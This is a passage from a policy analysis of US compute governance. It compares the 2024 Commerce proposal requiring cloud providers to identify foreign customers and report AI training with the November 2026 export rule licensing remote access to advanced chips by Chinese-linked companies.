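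The rule would also have left providers holding identity information about large numbers of people, possibly including scanned passports, and ITIF warned that hackers might try to steal it. The proposal's limits on access would have reduced this risk, but not as much as never collecting the information. The Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) argued that the rule also threatened free speech online. This concern was most serious for people living under repressive governments, who may rely on American services to communicate privately and would have counted as foreign customers. Dissidents might reasonably fear that their own governments would obtain the records. BIS could have met part of this objection by removing proxy services from the definition.

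### Customers who leave and providers too small to comply

NetChoice, a trade association that represents Amazon and Google, called the identity checks "overly burdensome" and said they could help foreign competitors, according to The Record's *Know-your-customer executive order facing stiff opposition from cloud industry*. NetChoice also said the rule would make the government more dependent on Microsoft, though Microsoft would have had the same duties as its rivals.

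The best evidence that customers would leave came from one expert who briefed NSTAC. The expert said their company lost significant business in another country when its government imposed identity checks, because customers did not want to provide the extra information. The NSTAC report names neither the company nor the country. Others told the committee that Alibaba and Huawei would gain most, especially in emerging markets where customers worry less about Chinese data collection.

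In Europe, the rule could have added to an existing dispute over American access to data. The CLOUD Act of 2018 confirmed that American authorities can use legal process to obtain data that American providers hold abroad. ITIF noted that France already used this law to justify a certification scheme that in effect shut American cloud companies out of its "trusted" category, and expected France to use the new rule the same way. BIS said it had tried to keep the proposal consistent with privacy law, because the law either did not protect the information or allowed an exemption, but it did not say which reason applied to which information.

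These arguments show that American companies could have lost some foreign customers, but not how many. The three largest American providers hold well over half of the world market, and a business that has built its systems on one cloud cannot easily move them to another. New customers could have gone elsewhere more easily. BIS's cost estimate left out lost sales, which the large providers seem to have feared most.

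For small providers, the problem was fixed costs. A $1 million identification system costs $100 per customer for a company with 10,000 customers, and 10 cents for one with 10 million. In both BIS's low and high estimates, a firm also spends slightly more each year updating its written program, a fixed cost, than checking new accounts. The rule could therefore have given large providers an advantage, even though they opposed it. NetChoice's comment suggests that Amazon and Google did not expect this advantage to outweigh their own costs and lost customers.

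The exemption for providers with good security programs might have widened the gap between large and small providers. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition objected that the proposal set no deadline for deciding on an exemption and no procedure for appealing if the Secretary withdrew one. A company with a large security team and many lawyers could take that risk more easily than a small web host. ITIF wanted to reverse the arrangement, with clear, lasting exemptions for companies that already worked to stop abuse and extra duties only for those that did not. This would have been cheaper, but Commerce would first have needed a way to tell the two groups apart.

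### Reporting training runs without inspecting them

The coalition said that cloud companies could not see what customers ran on their servers and so could not know whether someone was training an AI model. Even if they could look, most would lack the staff to judge whether a model met Commerce's technical conditions. ITIF added that many companies deliberately blocked their own access to customers' models and data because customers wanted their trade secrets protected.

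The coalition's objection holds for the contents of a model but much less for its size, which billing and hardware data can probably reveal, as Heim and colleagues argued. The objection is stronger for smaller training runs and for the questions about how the customer protected its model, which a provider could answer only by asking the customer.

The coalition proposed that providers should be able to rely on a customer's own certification of whether its AI model met the conditions. On its own, this would have let a dishonest customer avoid being reported by signing a false statement. Elsewhere in its comment, the coalition cited a better approach, a federal rule on television captions that lets a distributor rely on a program maker's certificate unless it knows, or should know, that the certificate is false. A similar rule for AI would have let a provider accept a customer's certification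 unless the customer's bill was too large for it to be true. Such a rule would have fit easily with the proposal's definition of knowledge, which covers deliberate ignorance.

ITIF also objected that the threshold treated everyone above it as a suspect and that malicious developers could stay just below it. The first objection overstates the proposal, which required a report but did not presume wrongdoing. The second is correct, but it applies to any numerical threshold.

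### Legal authority

The AI reports faced a more basic legal problem. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what communications providers may disclose about their customers. Salgado and Litt (2024) argued in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem* that Commerce could not require providers to hand over customer records without legal process, such as a subpoena. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, supported the rule's aim but reached the same conclusion about the reporting duty (CDT, 2024). It warned that providers covered by the act would have to break the law to comply with the rule.

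This objection applied less to the identity checks, because most of the records would have stayed with the provider until an investigator obtained them lawfully. Providers would have sent names, addresses and payment details straight to Commerce in the AI reports. The act has exceptions, including one for consent, so providers might have required foreign customers to agree to disclosure in their contracts. However, a court might not have accepted consent that was a condition of service. Some cloud services may also fall outside the act. BIS said the proposal did not conflict with any federal rules, but it could still have conflicted with a statute.

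The coalition also argued that the proposal went beyond IEEPA, which covers transactions involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. When an American rents a server from an American company, there is usually no such interest, yet the provider would have had to check the customer. Commerce had a reasonable answer, since IEEPA lets the president require records and reports about the foreign transactions it covers, and a provider cannot find those transactions without first sorting its customers. This is a stronger argument for asking Americans who they are than for making them prove it.

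IEEPA also forbids the president to regulate the movement of "information or informational materials" across borders, even indirectly. The coalition said that identity checks on proxy services and domain name resolution would regulate that movement by making these services more expensive for foreigners. The argument is stronger for services that mainly carry or direct internet traffic than for rented processors, which customers use to run programs. A narrower definition of IaaS would therefore have removed much of the problem.

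Commerce's plan for setting the AI threshold was harder to defend. The Administrative Procedure Act generally requires agencies to invite public comment before they adopt rules with the force of law, but it exempts interpretive rules, which explain what an existing rule means. BIS called its future technical conditions interpretive, but also described them as "binding". The coalition cited court decisions holding that an interpretation must follow from the text it interprets. Nobody can derive a figure such as 10^26 operations from the word "large", so the number itself would have created the legal duty.

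Biden ordered the Secretary to keep the conditions up to date, but an executive order cannot override a statute. BIS had invited comments on how to choose the conditions, but it had not proposed a specific number to comment on. It could have solved the problem by publishing each threshold for comment before adopting it, though this would have added some months' delay each time.

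## What happened to the proposal after January 2025

On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI. Two parts of the 2024 proposal, the reports on AI training and the resellers' identification programs, came from that order, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2024) explained. IEEPA gives its emergency powers to the president, and Commerce can use them only as far as the president delegates them, so the revocation removed the basis for both parts. Three days later, Trump told agencies to review what they had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his AI policy.

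The revocation did not cover Executive Order 13984, which Trump signed in 2021, and he does not appear to have withdrawn it since. The order's powers depend on the national emergency over cyberattacks, which lapses every April unless the president renews it. Trump renewed it in 2025. If he did so again in 2026, Commerce still has authority to require identity checks and impose special measures.

As of early December 2026, BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule or a notice of withdrawal under the proposal's identifying number, RIN 0694-AJ35. The proposal is not binding, and it could remain unfinished indefinitely because an agency does not have to withdraw a proposal it has stopped working on.

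If Commerce finished the rule under Trump's order alone, the rule would probably have a large gap. The design studio in Lisbon would have to identify itself to open an account with an American provider, but it might avoid the check by using a Portuguese reseller.

### From identifying customers to licensing chips

Both administrations turned to export controls instead. In its last week in office, the Biden administration published *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule revised BIS's controls on advanced chips and added a control on the weights of certain closed AI models. It would have required licenses for chips worldwide, with terms that varied by country. Companies generally had until May 15, 2025 to comply, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Shortly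 before that date, after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS said it would not enforce the rule and would replace it.

BIS issued guidance on cloud computing at the same time. It warned exporters that they might need a license to send chips to a foreign cloud provider if they knew that the provider would train AI models for Chinese companies and that the models would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The guidance placed no such requirement on exporters that knew only of ordinary commercial training.

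Know-your-customer (KYC) checks returned in January 2026 as a condition of exporting certain advanced chips to China. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how BIS would review these export applications. The buyer had to have "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. The applicant also had to give BIS a list of remote users who were located in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose ultimate parent company was headquartered there. BIS could refuse the sale, which was a stronger sanction than those in the 2024 proposal, but the checks applied only to chips sold under these licenses.

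The retreat from the Diffusion Rule also left exporters unsure which older controls still applied. BIS answered in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated May 31, that a company headquartered in China, or with a Chinese ultimate parent, still needed a license to receive advanced chips even if it was located elsewhere. BIS had introduced that requirement in November 2023. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) explains that the promise not to enforce the Diffusion Rule did not cover transactions involving such companies. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Norway therefore could not buy a thousand Nvidia H100s without a license, but it could still rent them from a Norwegian data center.

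That difference dates from a January 2009 BIS advisory opinion, which concluded that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations. BIS reaffirmed the opinion in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would amend the underlying statute to let Commerce control remote access itself. The bill does not appear to have become law before BIS acted on its own.

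### The license requirement of November 2026

BIS published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on November 19. It took effect the same day as an interim final rule, which binds companies while the agency collects comments. According to the bureau's announcement, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Stan (2026) reported in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. The rule also formally rescinded the regulations that implemented the Diffusion Rule. It refers to AI as "super intelligence" throughout, following another of Trump's executive orders.

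The central provision is a new section of the export regulations, 744.24. It requires a license to send advanced chips to a data center when the sender has "knowledge" that the data center will give certain companies access to a significant volume of computing power. These companies, or their ultimate parents, are headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the list of countries under an American arms embargo. The list includes China and more than 20 other countries. BIS will consider applications case by case.

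Suppose a data center in Norway orders 2,000 H100s and plans to rent half of them to a software company in Singapore whose ultimate parent is in Shenzhen. If the exporter knows of the plan, it must get a license before it ships the chips. If the data center finds this customer only a year later, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer must get the license, because section 744.24 also applies to later changes in use. This is true even if the company holding the chips took no part in the original sale, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The requirement also still applies if the operator builds the chips into a foreign-made server. The export regulations often exempt foreign products with only a small share of American content, but not in this case.

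### How much computing is too much

A volume is significant above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). TPP is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip performs per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of

990 × 16 = 15,840.

The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s:

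12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 758.

About 330 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips reach the same total of 12,000,000 TPP. At 16 bits, that is 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17. The cluster described in Biden's order had a theoretical maximum of 10^20, about 130 times as much.

Running at 40 percent of its maximum speed, a group of 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, and about a year to perform 10^25. Renting the group for a year would cost about $13 million at the assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. No developer would train one of the largest models from scratch this way. But BIS wanted to restrict running advanced models as well as training them. The low threshold makes more sense for running a model for many users or adapting one that somebody else has trained, since 760 chips are enough for either.

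The new threshold is also low compared with the Diffusion Rule's, which would have let an eligible buyer import up to 26,900,000 TPP of chips a year without a license, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. That is about 1,700 H100s. The comparison is rough because the Diffusion Rule counted chips delivered over a year, while the new threshold counts the computing power customers can access.

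An operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing the Singapore company's 1,000 chips between two buildings that work as one. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule adds together "linked data centers", meaning facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. But if the customer rented 500 chips from each of two unrelated operators, neither operator would exceed the limit. Training one model across both sites would probably be slower, but the customer could easily run separate copies of a finished model.

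BIS is less clear about how to count several Chinese customers of one data center. It refers in one place to computing power supplied to "an entity" and in another to computing power supplied to "companies". If an operator rented 400 H100s each to two unrelated Chinese companies, neither company would reach 12,000,000 TPP, but together they would. A cautious operator would count them together, and Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the machines that serve such customers from their other machines.

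### What operators must find out

Data centers and chip exporters must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers. They have to check whether anyone in Macau or the listed countries owns or controls a customer, even through other companies. In the Norwegian example, the data center operator must find out that the Singapore company has a parent in Shenzhen. If the Singapore company resells the computing, the operator also has to ask who uses it, because the license requirement covers indirect access. The operator would also have to find out about a Chinese shareholder with a small stake, but that stake alone would not trigger the license requirement, which depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters.

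This know-your-customer work differs from what BIS proposed in 2024, which would have required providers to collect the same list of details from every foreign customer. Under the November rule, the customer's corporate family and computing use matter most. A data center operator with a few dozen large customers can investigate each of them much more thoroughly than Amazon could investigate everyone who opens a trial account. The operator can also ignore the nationality of a customer too small to affect the threshold, if it is sure that the customer has no larger affiliate using the same machines.

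One exemption requires the kind of knowledge that cloud companies said in 2024 they did not have. The license requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops and social media companies use, because BIS does not consider them the same threat to national security. But a Chinese company like ByteDance both runs social media services and develops AI models. If ByteDance rented 5,000 chips, the cloud operator could see that from its own records, but not necessarily whether ByteDance was using them to recommend videos or to train a language model. The operator could ask for a written assurance, but it would need some way to notice if ByteDance later used the chips for something else.

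### Services that already existed

Many data centers had such customers before the rule. Those already supplying a significant volume must obtain a license to continue by February 17, 2027, 90 days after the effective date, or "face future export restrictions". Companies can comment until January 19, which leaves BIS about four weeks to change the rule before the license deadline.

The legal position of these services is uncertain. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's assertions about earlier deployments "contestable". A data center operator that bought its chips lawfully in 2025 and has rented them to the same Chinese company ever since has made no new export, and arguably no new transfer. For most of that time, it could cite BIS's published view that cloud access was not an export. This may be why BIS threatens such operators with restrictions on their future purchases. The threat could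 still work, because an operator that cannot buy new American chips will soon fall behind its competitors.

### Five countries with a higher risk of diversion

The rule separately requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is. BIS considers the risk that chips will be diverted from these countries higher than normal. American officials suspect one Singapore company, Megaspeed, of passing on Nvidia chips, according to Stan. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this requirement if the exporter files the required monthly reports.

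This exemption does not apply to the rule on remote access. An American cloud company could send chips to its own data center in Malaysia without a license, but would need one if it knew it would rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. The 2024 proposal had relied on American companies to supervise foreign resellers. The November rule also puts pressure on the countries that host the data centers, as BIS threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter controls on chips.

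### Chinese customers of data centers in the United States

The rule does not appear to cover a Chinese company that rents chips located in the United States. The license requirement applies when an item leaves the United States (an export), moves from one foreign country to another (a reexport), or changes user or use within a single foreign country (an in-country transfer). A chip that Nvidia delivers to a data center in Virginia, and that stays there, does none of these. Although BIS describes the requirement as covering data centers "wherever located", its summary of the rule refers to "overseas data centers" and its announcement to data centers "in third countries".

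According to Wiley, BIS has long held that no export takes place when foreigners use software on an American server without downloading it or receiving its code. In the firm's reading, the November rule narrows the old exemption for cloud services but does not abolish it. Other controls, such as those on American support for foreign military intelligence, could still apply to computing power rented in Virginia.

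A Chinese company may therefore need a license for access to 760 H100s in Norway but apparently does not need one under section 744.24 for access to 100,000 in Virginia. There is a case for treating the two differently, because American authorities can reach a data center in Virginia with a court order and its owner can cut the customer off. Egan and Heim preferred rented chips to exported ones for this reason, but they assumed that the provider would know who its customers were, and no general rule yet requires it to find out. The 2024 proposal would have applied to rentals like the one in Virginia.

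### The two rules compared

| | 2024 proposal | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | American IaaS providers and, through them, their foreign resellers | Chip exporters, and owners and operators of data centers abroad |
| Which customers matter | All foreign persons | Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country |
| What triggers the main duty | Opening an account, or training a large AI model | Supplying more than 12,000,000 TPP |
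| What the company must do | Check identity, keep records, report training | Investigate customers and obtain a license |
| Machines in the United States | Covered | Apparently not covered |
| Statute | IEEPA | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 |
| Status in early December 2026 | Apparently unfinished | In force, open for comment |

The November rule is stricter where it applies, because BIS can refuse permission instead of only learning that a training run exists. It is also narrower, and does not cover British or Saudi developers. Since the 2024 reporting duty never took effect, neither document requires a report to Commerce when such a developer trains a model of any size on rented American chips.

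The November rule also does little about hacking, the reason for Trump's 2021 order. BIS lists cyber-espionage among the dangers of advanced AI, but the rule does not stop an attacker from renting a single server in Virginia to hack the American hospital in the earlier example, because the attacker uses far less than 12,000,000 TPP and the server never leaves the country.

The change of statute helped BIS act faster. Commerce cited the Export Control Reform Act as its authority to impose the changes without advance notice and comment, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Commerce had taken three years after Trump's order just to publish the 2024 proposal. The new basis also avoids the coalition's objections to using IEEPA. BIS has a strong claim to decide where American chips may go and for what purpose, and it chose to regulate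 rentals by attaching conditions to the chips. Its claim is weaker for services that began before the rule, where it must explain why a rental it did not regard as an export now needs a license.
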